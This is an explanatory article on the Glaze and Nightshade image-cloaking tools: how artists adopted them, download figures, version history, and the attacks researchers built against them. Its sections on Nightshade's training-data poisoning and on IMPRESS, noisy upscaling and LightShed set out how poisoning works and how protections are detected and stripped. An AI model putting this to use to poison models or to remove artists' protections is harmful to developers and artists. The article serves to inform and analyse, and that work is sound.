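# Glaze and Nightshade: how artists took up the tools, and the recognition they received

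## What Glaze and Nightshade do and why artists wanted them

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that make small changes to digital images so that AI models trained on them learn the wrong thing. Glaze distorts what a model learns about one artist's style, while Nightshade distorts what it learns about an ordinary word such as "cow". The SAND Lab (Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data) at the University of Chicago developed both programs, releasing Glaze in March 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. The lab is led by the computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, who publishes as Haitao Zheng.

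### Scraped pictures and copied styles

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney turn a written prompt into a picture. Their developers train them on enormous numbers of captioned images from the web. One widely used collection, LAION-5B, covers more than five billion. The people who assemble such collections usually discard images with very short or ill-fitting captions, but they do not screen for copyright, as Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Glaze*. The collections therefore included paintings that artists had posted to attract customers.

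That alone made famous artists easy to imitate. The training data held so many labelled works by Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter, that users could imitate his style just by adding his name to a prompt. Zhao says in University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* that Midjourney users did this up to 150,000 times a month.

Obscurity gave lesser-known artists some protection until people began fine-tuning image models. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of images, such as one artist's portfolio. Shan and colleagues found that as few as 20 pictures were enough, and that the training took under 20 minutes on a cheap consumer graphics card. The model could then draw any subject in that artist's style. The researchers call it style mimicry when someone uses an image model to produce new pictures in a particular artist's style without the artist's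 consent. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user built such a model from the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave it away. Online marketplaces for custom models followed.

In their conference slides for *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues use the painter Kelly McKernan as their example. McKernan lived on commissions and print sales, and found buyers by posting samples online. More than 50 of McKernan's paintings ended up in LAION-5B without consent, payment or credit. McKernan had first noticed strangers using their name as a prompt, according to Michigan Public's *New tools help artists fight AI by directly disrupting the systems* (2023), and later joined a class-action lawsuit against Stability AI and other companies. Zhao says on the University of Chicago podcast *Big Brains* that McKernan's income then fell so far within a year that rent became a daily worry.

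That is one case, and Zhao is an advocate, so it can't show how much of the loss came from AI images. But it does show why "stop posting" was poor advice, since the samples that exposed McKernan to copying also brought in the work.

### From Fawkes to Glaze

Before the lab made tools for artists, it built Fawkes to protect people from facial recognition. A person altered their photographs with Fawkes before posting them, and a system that trained on those photographs without permission would then fail to identify the person. *Fawkes* (2020) reports 100% protection against the systems Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ were running at the time, but warns that a future workaround could expose the photographs again.

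Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator, had found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect pictures of herself. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) recounts that she emailed the lab to ask whether it could also protect her art. It could not, and Zhao remembers the researchers' first reaction as "Why does art need protection?" The magazine places Van Deun's email in or before June 2022. The Glaze paper dates contact from the professional art community to September, by which time image generators were in wide use and the question made more sense.

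In November 2022 the Concept Art Association, an artists' advocacy group, held an online town hall about generative AI. Van Deun had suggested that the lab attend. Karla Ortiz, the concept artist who hosted the event, said she would love a tool that returned bananas whenever someone typed her name into a prompt. During the questions, Zhao offered the lab's help. Zheng said on *Big Brains* that she was listening while she cooked dinner and was shocked by what the artists described.

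Work on Glaze began that December, and in January 2023 the team surveyed the people it hoped to help. Of 1,207 respondents, 1,156 were artists. Among them, 97% expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, and 88% thought it would put students off studying art. When the team showed them imitations of 23 artists, 77% judged the imitations successful or very successful. More than 95% posted their work online, and 53% of those had already removed some of it or posted less, or expected to.

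These figures don't represent the whole profession, because artists already engaged with the issue passed the survey around their own networks, which probably drew in the most worried. The survey was more useful as a design study. The team showed each artist pairs of original and altered pictures and asked whether they would post the altered one. More than 92% said yes at the setting that became standard in the team's tests, and nearly a third accepted a setting that left clearly visible marks.

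The University of Chicago's announcement of Glaze credits the research to the group that Zheng and Zhao lead, and Zheng co-authored both the Glaze and Nightshade papers. Shawn Shan, then a PhD student, was the first author of both papers and coded the algorithm behind Glaze. Some coverage calls Zhao "the creator" of the tools, which leaves out most of the people who made them. Zheng has also argued for the approach in public, including in a talk that TEDxChicago's *Join Heather Zheng* announced for September 2025, on using invisible changes to digital content to rebalance power between individuals and AI developers.

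### How Glaze computes a cloak

The team tried running Fawkes on paintings, but it performed poorly even when its changes were plainly visible. Fawkes was designed for face recognition models, which mostly store what distinguishes one person from another, so a small change aimed at identity has a large effect. An image generator has to be able to rebuild the whole picture, so its internal description combines objects, positions, colours and style. Fawkes targeted all of these at once and used up its allowance of visible change on features unrelated to style.

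Glaze therefore has to act on style alone, although nobody has defined artistic style mathematically. It does this by making a second version of the picture that differs only in style and using it as a target.

1. Glaze picks a target style. It compares the artist's work with a large set of candidates (1,119 in the paper's experiments), keeps those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance from it, and chooses one at random. A style too close to the artist's own would be useless: an impressionist whose pictures registered as Fauvist might see no visible difference in the copies.
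2. An existing image model repaints the picture in the target style and leaves the subject and layout roughly as they were.
3. Glaze computes a faint change to the original, the cloak, that brings the model's internal description of it close to the description of the repainted version.

The artist posts the cloaked original and never publishes the repainted version. Shan and colleagues write the third step as an optimization problem:

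$$\min_{\delta_x}\; Dist\big(\Phi(x+\delta_x),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_x| < p$$

Here $x$ is the original artwork and $\delta_x$ is the cloak, so $x+\delta_x$ is the picture the artist posts. $T$ is the target style, and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the artwork repainted in that style. $\Phi$ is the feature extractor, the part of an image model that converts a picture into a list of numbers called its features. $Dist$ measures how far apart two such lists are. $|\delta_x|$ is the amount of change a human viewer would perceive, and $p$ is the most that Glaze allows. Glaze computes the cloak that brings the features of the posted picture as close as possible to those of the repainted one without exceeding $p$.

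To measure the visible change, Glaze uses LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which tracks distortion as people perceive it. The program then folds the limit into the quantity it minimizes:

$$\min_{\delta_x}\; \lVert \Phi(\Omega(x,T)) - \Phi(x+\delta_x) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max(LPIPS(\delta_x) - p,\ 0)$$

The second term is zero while the cloak is within the limit and grows once the cloak exceeds it. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term.

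A cloak can work even if it moves the features only part of the way to the target, because any shift in an image generator's features changes the picture it produces. For example, a portrait with a trace of Van Gogh's thick brushwork is already a poor forgery of a realist painter's work. A face recognition system is less sensitive because it only picks an identity, and a slight shift often leaves its answer unchanged.

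### The 2023 tests

To test the tool, the team tried to mimic artists' styles itself. It fine-tuned two models on cloaked and uncloaked pictures. One was Stable Diffusion 2.1, the newest version as of December 2022, and the other was DALL·E-mega, an open-source model that follows the design of OpenAI's first DALL·E. The team also uploaded pictures to scenario.gg, a commercial service that trained models on customers' images using an undisclosed method. Artists then compared the imitations with real works and rated the protection. The table gives the share who called it successful or very successful, with $p$ at 0.05.

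| Model or service | Whose art | Without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Current artists | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Historical artists | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega | Current artists | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega | Historical artists | 29.8% | 96.8% |
| scenario.gg | Current artists | 6.2% | 92.5% |
| scenario.gg | Historical artists | 7.2% | 92.1% |

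The score counts failed imitations, whatever made them fail. In the DALL·E-mega rows, nearly a third of the judgements called the "protection" successful even though none had been applied, because the model drew badly.

The team also tried to remove the cloak by adding random noise to the cloaked pictures before training, or by compressing them heavily. Protection stayed above 87.4%, and above 85.3% when the team also cleaned up the resulting images. It stayed above 88.7% against a model that the team had trained specifically to resist cloaks. But much of this success came from the countermeasures ruining the output, because models trained on noisy pictures produce noisy pictures. Counting ruined output as protection is reasonable, since a mimic who wants saleable copies has failed either way. However, the results are little evidence of how Glaze would perform against a method that could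 remove a cloak cleanly. According to the University of Chicago project page for Glaze, an attack from June 2024 had significant results against an early version.

Two further results matter for established artists, whose older work other people already have. When only a quarter of the pictures in the mimic's training set had cloaks, raters still judged the protection successful 87.2% of the time. Glaze also did almost as well for the historical artists in the table, a harder test because both models had already trained on some of their paintings. The project page's more cautious description is now the better guide for an artist deciding whether to use Glaze. It describes the tool as less effective, or ineffective, for styles that a base model already contains, such as Van Gogh's.

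### Nightshade

Glaze only helps artists who find it, understand it and have a computer that can run it. Zhao says on *Big Brains* that the team came to think this could never be enough, since most of the world's artists would not hear of the tool. Glaze also did not stop the scraping of art without permission or payment, the practice that had angered many survey respondents most.

Nightshade targets scraping through poisoning, which means putting altered images where developers will collect them so that a model learns a false link between words and pictures. The project's example, which MediaNama (2024) quotes, is a picture of a cow in a green field. People still see a cow, but a model in training processes it as something like a large leather purse lying in the grass. After training on enough such pictures, the model may produce a handbag floating in space when someone asks for a cow flying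 in space.

A cruder way to do this is to post a picture of a cat with the caption "a picture of a dog", as Shan explained to Keegan (2023) in *Meet Nightshade*. Software can catch that because the picture and caption clearly don't match. Nightshade leaves the caption true and alters the picture, much as Glaze does, but the change targets the subject rather than the style.

Nightshade needs surprisingly few poisoned images. Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed bad samples to make up close to 20% of the training data, which seemed hopeless against a model trained on billions of images. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) saw in *Nightshade* that what matters is the number of training images linked to a particular word, usually in the thousands, rather than the total. In their tests on four models, the effects began at around 50 poisoned images for a concept, about 100 were enough for a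 working attack, and at 200 the success rate passed 84%. The damage also spread to related concepts, an effect they call bleed-through.

According to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, the attack is strongest when it alters every image of a concept in the same way. If one artist's cows register as handbags and another's as toasters, the effect is weaker. The program therefore prompts for a single tag that names the main subject of each picture. Nightshade is no use against a finished model, because a developer has to collect the altered pictures and train on them first.

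An artist who cloaks a portfolio with Glaze gets some protection for it, whatever anyone else does, but Nightshade offers an individual very little. Zheng calls Nightshade "a collective copyright protection" and says it has to work at scale. If enough creators use it, she says, checking and cleaning scraped pictures will cost more than paying for a licence. She does not want to stop people from building image models, and says that developers who use data ethically have nothing to fear from the tool.

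The experiments support only part of this reasoning. They show that poisoned pictures damage a model that trains on them. It is a guess that developers would respond by buying licences, and that depends on how hard the poison is to find. Shan told Keegan that filtering would also be a win for artists, because developers would then be leaving out the pictures that artists wanted left out. The user guide, however, advises against labelling a picture as Nightshaded, since trainers could then filter it out and the poison would have no effect. Both positions are right, but they serve different goals. Easy filtering would give artists who use Nightshade an opt-out that works, but it wouldn't make developers pay for art. For that, altered pictures would have to be common across many subjects and hard to tell from clean ones.

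## How artists get the tools and how many have downloaded them

Artists can use the tools through desktop programs, a web service called WebGlaze, or Cara, a social platform for artists with Glaze built in. The desktop programs came first, and artists did much to spread them. Shan and colleagues say that artists helped design Glaze's interface, made how-to videos for YouTube and managed Instagram ad campaigns to win over their peers.

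### The desktop programs

To use Glaze on a computer, an artist opens a finished picture in the program and chooses how strong the cloak should be and how long the program should spend computing it. The program then produces an altered copy to post in place of the original. All of this happens on the artist's own machine. According to the University of Chicago, the team designed Glaze to run without a network, and the program contacts the lab's servers only to check for updates. The team keeps the source code private to make it harder to design attacks on Glaze.

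Hardware is the main obstacle to this route. A graphics card does the computation far faster than an ordinary processor, and many artists don't own a suitable one. The team sends people to WebGlaze if they have a Mac, a card from AMD or Intel, or one of three weaker NVIDIA models (the GTX 1550, 1650 and 1660). The Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* lists support for NVIDIA's newest cards, the 50-series, as the new feature of Glaze 2.2 for Windows. The tool also suits some kinds of art badly. The cloak is more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so a cartoonist may see marks that an oil painter would not.

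The first version of Nightshade couldn't use the graphics chips in Macs. By April 2024 the team had found a workaround for Apple's M1, M2 and M3 chips, according to The Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* (2024). Setting up the program requires an internet connection because it fetches some components from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A 20-minute job can take five hours if the artist also has a web browser or a big game running, according to the University of Chicago user guide.

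When the team released Nightshade, they advised artists whose style someone might copy not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone, without Glaze. An artist who wants both effects has to install two programs and wait for each one.

### WebGlaze

The team had imagined its users working at desktop computers and uploading samples to online portfolios. After the release, it learned that many had old machines without a graphics card and many others worked on tablets or phones. In August 2023 it opened WebGlaze, a free service that runs Glaze on a remote server and works in any browser.

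An artist first asks for an invitation by direct message on Twitter or Instagram, or by email, which is slower. Any human artist who doesn't use generative AI can have one, whatever their medium or experience. The invitation link works once, to register an account. The artist then logs in, enters an email address, picks an image and an intensity, and submits the form. According to the Glaze Project, the service sorts an artist's first picture into a broad style category and stores the category on the account. The "default" intensity is the one the team recommends for that style, and there are two stronger settings. The server computes the cloak, emails the altered picture to the artist, and then deletes both the original and the altered version.

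The project says that even its own members can't see the images artists upload to WebGlaze. WebGlaze users have to trust that claim, but desktop users don't, because they never send their images anywhere to be processed.

WebGlaze first ran on Amazon's cloud, using free credits that expired after a year. It now runs on a graphics server in the basement of the lab's building, which costs the project little because the university already owned it. The project's general page on Glaze still describes the Amazon arrangement, but the WebGlaze page gives the later account.

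All users share one server with limited capacity, so each has a daily and a weekly limit. These limits matter little to someone who posts a new painting every week, but they are an obstacle for an artist who wants to protect years of old work. The service also shows how busy it is, and users with a working desktop program are asked to keep using it. The computing time is fixed at medium.

Some of the known faults are minor. Japanese characters in a file name can cause a server error, and artists who reopen an invitation link they have already used see an invalid page. An early fault was more serious because users could not see it. The service automatically checked whether a cloak was strong enough, but it measured only how much of the new style had appeared, not how much of the old one remained. Some pictures passed even though the artist's own style could still be copied, so the team replaced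 the check with the style-specific settings.

### Cara

Cara, a platform founded by the photographer Jingna Zhang, saves artists a step by letting them apply Glaze as they post. Zhang opened it for public testing in January 2023, soon after artists protested against AI images on ArtStation, an established portfolio site. She paid for Cara herself and ran it with volunteers, according to Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara*. She also avoided venture funding so that investors could not steer it away from serving its artists.

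Cara's rules on AI go further than those of most social networks. *Cara (app)*, a March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes them. Cara won't host AI-generated portfolios unless regulation resolves the ethical and privacy problems with training data. Hive, an outside moderation company, screens uploads for AI images. Cara also adds a "NoAI" tag to members' art to show that the owner does not consent to AI training, but crawlers (programs that automatically collect web pages and images) can ignore it.

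Cara added Glaze on 1 December 2023. A member uploads one or more pictures, turns Glaze on for the post and chooses an intensity. Cara publishes the post once the cloaks are ready and tells the member by email and in the app, according to PetaPixel's *Cara’s Glaze Integration Provides Artists Protection Against AI Scraping*. Portfolio accounts had access first, and ordinary "community" accounts were due to follow in waves. More than 5,000 people joined the waiting list in the first week. Using Glaze is optional, though some coverage gave the impression that everything on Cara goes through it. Aftermath made that mistake and then corrected it.

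Each account had a daily allowance of Glaze credits. In April 2024 Zhang complained that people who took no part in the community were opening several accounts and using up the credits on each. On 29 May Cara paused Glaze for community accounts, the default type, citing "security and access issues".

Days later, Cara grew from about 40,000 users to 650,000 in a week, as artists on Instagram looked for an alternative. Meta had announced that it would train its AI on users' posts to its platforms, starting on 26 June 2024. Partway through Cara's growth, 80 Level's *Anti-AI Art Portfolio Platform Cara Reaches 300,000 Users* reported that membership had sextupled over a weekend and that the site kept crashing. Statista's *Cara* puts downloads of the phone app at about 314,000 in the first days of June.

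Most of the newcomers joined the site just after its default account had lost access to Glaze. The surge in sign-ups shows how angry artists were with Meta, but it is very weak evidence of how many pictures they cloaked. The March 2026 article still records the pause and mentions no reopening.

According to PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026), a Reddit user claimed in August 2026 to have copied more than 12 million works from Cara, about 12 terabytes, for under $10. The claim is the latest indication of the platform's size. Zhang said that Cara already had measures against bots and scraping. It also had a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may collect from a website. None of this prevented the copying. The best argument for offering Glaze on such a site is that a cloak stays in a picture after someone has taken it. It is not known how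 many of the 12 million works were cloaked.

### The download figures

The team distributes the desktop programs itself, so the public download figures depend on its own count. Most appear in university announcements, including those by Redenbaugh (2023) and Claire Fu for the computer science department, or in University of Chicago Magazine, which quotes Zhao. Outsiders have repeated the figures, but none was in a position to check them. They include the news site DailyAI, the awards body Chicago Innovation in *UChicago SAND Lab*, and the researchers who built LightShed, a removal attack on both tools. The University of Cambridge, where some of those researchers work, rounds their 8.8 million up to "almost nine million".

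| Date | Downloads | Program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Over 740,000 | Glaze alone | Shan and colleagues |
| September 2023 | Over 1 million | Glaze alone | Redenbaugh |
| Late 2023 | Over 1.3 million | Glaze alone | Chicago Innovation |
| Winter 2023–24 | About 1.6 million | Glaze alone | University of Chicago |
| January 2024, first five days | Over 250,000 | Nightshade alone | DailyAI |
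| Autumn 2024 | 3.75 million | Glaze alone | Fu |
| Autumn 2024 | Just under 1 million | Nightshade alone | Fu |
| December 2024 | 5 million | Glaze alone | University of Chicago Magazine |
| Probably early 2025 | Almost 7 million | Glaze alone | University of Chicago Magazine |
| June 2025 | Over 8.8 million | Both | LightShed |
| May 2026 | Over 13 million, in more than 160 countries | Both | University of Chicago |

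The figures from autumn 2024 to early 2025 are hard to reconcile. Glaze took most of 2024 to go from 1.6 million to 3.75 million. By these figures, it then gained well over a million by December and almost two million more within a few months. Growth may have sped up that much, but Fu's separate figures for Glaze and Nightshade add up to about 4.7 million, so the five million that Zhao gave for Glaze may have been a total for both programs. The table gives a fair idea of the scale of interest but not of growth from one season to the next.

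### What a download count measures

A download count can include the same person several times. An illustrator who installs Glaze and Nightshade on a laptop and a desktop, and later installs a new version of each program on both machines, adds eight downloads. The count also includes downloads by people who tried Glaze once and disliked the marks it left on their images, people whose computers couldn't run it, and researchers who wanted to break it.

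The download count also misses people who use only WebGlaze or Cara, who can protect pictures for years without downloading anything. Because the desktop program sends no images back, nobody knows how many pictures have a cloak. The program's periodic checks for updates might give the team a rough idea of how many copies are still in use, but the published figures all count downloads.

The two most recent totals show how much depends on repeat downloads. Between June 2025 and May 2026 the combined count rose from 8.8 million to 13 million, which is 4.2 million downloads in about 11 months. If $r$ is the share of those downloads made by people who already had one of the programs, then

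$$\text{new users per month} \approx \frac{4{,}200{,}000}{11} \times (1 - r) \approx 380{,}000 \times (1 - r)$$

If nobody downloaded more than once ($r = 0$), the tools gained about 380,000 users a month, or 4.2 million over the whole period. If three in four downloads were updates, copies for second machines or copies of the second program ($r = 0.75$), they gained about 95,000 users a month, or roughly one million in all. Neither value of $r$ is based on data, but three in four isn't unreasonably high, since seven of the eight downloads by the illustrator with two computers were repeats.

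From Glaze's release in March 2023 to June 2025, the two programs averaged about 325,000 downloads a month, a little below the later rate. So people kept downloading the software after the publicity around its launch had passed. They could have been new artists, existing users installing updates, or both.

### Sign-ups and surveys

WebGlaze accounts come closer to a count of people than downloads do, because each account needs an invitation. Redenbaugh reported in September 2023 that 1,700 artists had signed up in two weeks, a pace of about 3,700 a month. Glaze had passed a million downloads in just under six months, an average of around 175,000 a month, or about fifty times the sign-up rate. This ratio doesn't measure the share of downloads that came from working artists, since WebGlaze was new, restricted and meant for people who could not run the desktop program.

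A more direct method is to ask artists what they use. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, mainly to find out how they deal with AI crawlers. Of these, 169 had done something in response to AI-generated art, and 71% of that group, about 120 people or 59% of the whole sample, said they used Glaze. Glaze was better known in this sample than robots.txt, one of the web's oldest and simplest ways of turning crawlers away, which only 41% had heard of before the survey. Other artists posted less, uploaded smaller versions of their pictures or moved from Instagram to Cara, and some mentioned using Nightshade.

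The 59% is not a reliable estimate for artists in general. The researchers recruited through artists' social circles and professional networks, including private Discord channels and social media groups, and asked participants to pass the survey on. News of Glaze had spread among artists in much the same way. Two of the researchers, Shan and Zhao, also helped create the tool. About two-thirds of the respondents considered themselves professionals and more than half lived in North America, so the sample is weak evidence about hobbyists or about artists in most of the 160 countries.

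The survey's wording also doesn't distinguish an artist who cloaked one picture in 2023 from one who cloaks everything, since both could say that they use Glaze. Liu and colleagues' research on artists and robots.txt gives a reason for caution about such answers. Of the respondents who had never heard of robots.txt, 75% said after a short explanation that they would probably adopt it. The researchers also examined the websites of more than 1,100 artists. Squarespace, the most popular host among them, lets users turn AI crawlers away with a single button, and 49 of the 293 artists there had used it.

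## Version updates and the attacks that prompted them

The SAND Lab released at least seven versions of Glaze between March 2023 and November 2026. Only version 2.1 was a direct response to a published attack. The others mostly made the cloak less visible, sped up the program, or adapted it to new image models and graphics cards.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | March 2023 | First public release |
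| 1.0 | June 2023 | Less visible cloaks, shorter computing time |
| 1.1 | Autumn 2023 | Recommended settings for each style in place of an automatic self-check |
| 1.1.1 | October 2023 on WebGlaze, February 2024 in a desktop listing | Fix for a bug that left extra marks |
| 2.0 | April 2024 | Stronger protection against newer models, especially for smooth art |
| 2.1 | Mid-2024 | Resistance to the "noisy upscaling" attack |
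| 2.2 | Probably 2025 or later | Support for NVIDIA's 50-series cards on Windows |

### From the beta to version 2.2

Karla Ortiz's *Musa Victoriosa* was the first painting published with a Glaze cloak. Thacker (2023) showed it in *Glaze protects artists’ images from ‘unethical AI models’*, which reported the beta on 16 March and added news of version 1.0 on 28 June. People outside the lab soon tried to imitate the painting. The Glaze Project included one attempt in its 2023 conference slides, along with its plans to test such attacks, reduce the visible marks and keep up with new image models.

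Version 1.0 made most of its changes in parts of a picture where people are less likely to notice them, according to 80 Level's *Glaze 1.0 Has Been Launched*. It also ran faster. In Tom's Hardware's *Glaze 1.0 Modifies Art to Block AI-Generated Imitations*, the reviewer used a computer with a fast NVIDIA card and waited about 45 seconds per picture at the "faster" setting and 100 seconds at the slowest. The preview button didn't work, so artists had to run the whole computation to see how the marks would look.

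The main reason for version 2.0 was Stable Diffusion XL, a newer open model that anyone could fine-tune. Zhao told VentureBeat that imitations of an artist who used 2.0 would contain more disruptive flaws than before. He also said that Glaze now took two minutes per picture on some older graphics cards, down from four. The largest speedup was on Macs with Apple's own chips, where Glaze ran more than five times faster because it could now use their graphics hardware, according to 80 Level's *Artists' Protection Against AI Glaze Gets More Effective With New Version*.

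Zhao saw no point in supporting Glaze 1 any longer and said the lab would stop offering it. But owners of older Intel Macs had no newer edition to install. CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0* reported that theirs was still at version 1.1.1. Two months later, a published attack was most effective against that generation. WebGlaze was the better choice for these users, since the team updated it along with the main program.

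The team also hoped to merge Glaze and Nightshade. In October 2023, Creative Bloq reported that the researchers were considering releasing Nightshade as an optional part of Glaze and WebGlaze, or as open-source code. They released it as a separate program instead, because they were still testing how the changes made by the two programs interact in one picture. They told artists who wanted both to run Nightshade first and Glaze second, and warned that the result might have more visible marks. The Glaze Project promised a combined tool "when ready" but has not announced one. In November 2026 it still listed the programs separately, and its newest version of Glaze was 2.2.

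### Why version 1.1 dropped its self-check

The automatic check that let some weak cloaks through relied on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Its score can show, for example, how well an imitation fits the description of a particular style.

Suppose an artist draws realistic charcoal portraits and Glaze picks an abstract style like Jackson Pollock's as the target. A mimic's model trained on the cloaked portraits might produce faces with splashes of paint across them. CLIP would detect plenty of the abstract style in these pictures, so the cloak would pass. But the charcoal shading, which is what the artist's customers pay for, could still be recognizable under the paint. A check therefore has to measure both how much of the target style appears and how much of the artist's own style remains.

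According to The Glaze Project, the team learned this in late September or early October 2023 by running the full mimicry process many times and inspecting the imitations. Version 1.1 replaced the check with style-specific settings, which the team chose by running further full tests and inspecting the results themselves.

The new settings are based on better evidence, but they apply to categories rather than individual pictures. An artist whose work is unusual for its category now gets no warning if the recommended cloak is too weak. Pictures that had passed the old check and were already online did not benefit from the change unless their owners cloaked and posted them again.

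### Stronger cloaks and visible marks

Shan explained in the University of Chicago announcement of Glaze that larger changes to a picture protect it better. The changes are most visible on flat colours, where an artist must either accept them or choose weaker protection.

Several updates tried to ease this trade-off, but a bug in version 1.1 left significantly more marks until 1.1.1 fixed it, according to Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024). The team promised that cloaks in version 2.0 would be stronger and harder to see, especially on anime and cartoons. The illustrator Super Furet agreed that the marks were much less aggressive, in a post that CG Channel reproduced.

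Researchers who later attacked the tool reported the opposite. *New Glaze 2.0 Tool Still Fails to Stop AI from Copying Artwork*, a republished appendix to their study, describes the marks from 2.0 as more visible than those from 1.1.1 and spread evenly over the picture. The researchers compared the versions on one artist's work at the highest protection setting. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because 2.0 could have made the marks less visible at ordinary settings but more visible at the highest. The University of Chicago project page credits 2.0 with "great strides" on flat colours and smooth backgrounds but still lists them as a weakness.

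### IMPRESS and earlier attempts

Spawning, a company that runs an opt-out scheme for AI training, was among the first to claim a removal attack, a method that tries to detect or strip the protection before someone trains a model on the picture. Spawning reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it had bypassed Glaze in under an hour. It cloaked eight works by Salvador Dalí at the default settings, tried to remove the cloaks, fine-tuned one model on each set, and asked both models for a painting of a clock. Spawning called the comparison subjective, and the test was limited to one famous painter and one prompt. The company also had its own approach to promote, but it shared its findings with the Glaze team, who had asked for this kind of trial.

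IMPRESS, presented at the NeurIPS conference in late 2023, was a more formal attempt to "purify" protected pictures. Its researchers tested it on style mimicry, which they illustrated with imitations of Claude Monet, and on image editing. They also gave the Glaze team their code. After running it, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argued in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that the method had little effect for artists who were not famous historical figures, that the original study measured success badly, and that purifying ordinary, uncloaked pictures made imitations of them worse.

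The most important objection is the first, that an image model has already been trained on many Monets and so may produce a convincing one even if it learned very little from the purified pictures. The model has no such head start with the living illustrators Glaze is meant to protect. But the objection is hard to reconcile with the team's own tests, in which cloaks also worked for historical artists. If cloaks can suppress a famous style, an attack that brings the style back has removed some of their effect. The objection is a good reason to doubt that IMPRESS endangered most Glaze users, but a weaker reason to think that cloaks on well-known styles were safe.

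The team did not present any release as an answer to IMPRESS. Version 2.0 came out four months after the reply, and its announced improvements concern newer versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Noisy upscaling and version 2.1

The attack that did lead to an update came from Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They released the study in June 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Their most effective method, noisy upscaling, uses an image model to redraw much of a picture's fine detail, which removes the cloak along with it.

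The researchers told the Glaze Project about their attack before publishing, and the team confirmed that it had a significant effect on Glaze 1. For Glaze 2.0, the team reported only "some impact", while *New Glaze 2.0 Tool Still Fails to Stop AI from Copying Artwork* describes almost perfect mimicry. Part of the difference may arise because the team first tested its own reconstruction of the attack. The original code, which the researchers later shared, produced better pictures.

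According to the Glaze Project, the attack damages the artwork because it replaces the artist's own pixels as well as the cloak. Heavily textured paintings lose much of the style the mimic wanted, and faces and high-contrast art are also degraded. The attack works better on pictures with smooth colours, which have little fine detail to lose. This makes the cloak easiest to remove from flat-colour art, where it is also most visible.

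The team released 2.1 with what it called "short term tweaks" to the method in 2.0, and planned to add them to WebGlaze the same week. Hönig and colleagues accept that 2.1 protects against the specific attacks in their study. The team's own evidence is a set of sample images of detailed photographs, textured art and smooth art. It gave no success rate like those in the original paper, so it is hard to tell how much 2.1 improved protection, especially since the team says the effect of the attack varies a great deal between artists. The team also said it was planning a stronger, longer-term update. The only later version it has announced, 2.2, added support for new graphics cards.

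Even a complete fix would not answer the researchers' main argument. The makers of Glaze have to choose a cloak before an artist posts the picture, and that cloak has to withstand every training method anyone might use afterwards. A mimic can wait, study the current version and choose a method that gets around it.

### LightShed

Researchers in Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio went further in 2025 with LightShed, which identifies protected pictures and then removes the protection. According to the University of Cambridge, it detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. That figure does not cover Glaze, but the researchers say neither tool can reliably keep a picture out of training.

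Detection on that scale is a serious problem for Nightshade, because Zheng's case for the tool depends on poison being expensive to find and remove. Suppose that LightShed also made mistakes on 0.02% of ordinary pictures, a rate that may not hold outside the tests. A developer who screened a collection of five billion would then wrongly flag

$$5{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0002 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

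pictures, and could throw them all away without missing them. The cost of running the detector would matter more, but the developer would pay for that once per picture.

Removal also deprives artists of the opt-out that filtering would give them, because a developer can clean the picture and then train on it. The LightShed researchers provide their code only on request and only for research. That may slow casual misuse, but a large developer with its own research staff could build a similar system from the published paper.

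The team has not announced a release that counters LightShed. In July 2026, more than a year after the attack became public, the University of Chicago page on Glaze still listed two known attacks, IMPRESS and noisy upscaling. The newest version of Nightshade on The Glaze Project's download page is 1.0.2, a Mac bug fix from April 2024. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's creators, described the work as a chance to "co-evolve defenses" with other researchers and artists.

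### Whether a breakable cloak is worth using

An artist can't update the protection on a picture that someone else has already copied. Spawning objected early on that artists would have to protect their work again after every new attack. The LightShed researchers went further, saying in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that the tools give "only a false sense of protection". The Glaze team itself warns users that a future method could expose art that is safe today.

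The Glaze Project compares Glaze to firewalls, virus scanners and spam filters, which people use because they prevent harm, even though none is perfect or future-proof. When an attack succeeds, the team will repair the tool, and artists will install the new version and cloak their pictures again. In Scientific American, Zhao calls this a cat-and-mouse game.

The comparison with a firewall is only partly right. A firewall stays between the attacker and the computer, so its owner can strengthen it after each attack, but a cloak is copied along with the picture. Putting a new cloak on an old painting helps against people who download it later, but doesn't change copies that were already downloaded. For example, any works that the Reddit user copied from Cara in 2026 will keep whatever cloaks they had that day, if any.

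A better argument for Glaze is that delay has value. Someone who wants cheap imitations of a popular illustrator this month may give up if the first attempt fails, and the illustrator keeps the commissions. Whether an artist gains overall depends on what they would have done without Glaze. An artist who would have posted the picture anyway risks only some computing time and a few visible marks, but one who would have kept it offline, as many in the team's 2023 survey were doing, takes a risk that no update can undo. The artist Zakuga told Scientific American that the tools brought some comfort. That comfort does no harm if artists understand that the protection may be temporary, but it is dangerous if it leads them to post work they would have held back.

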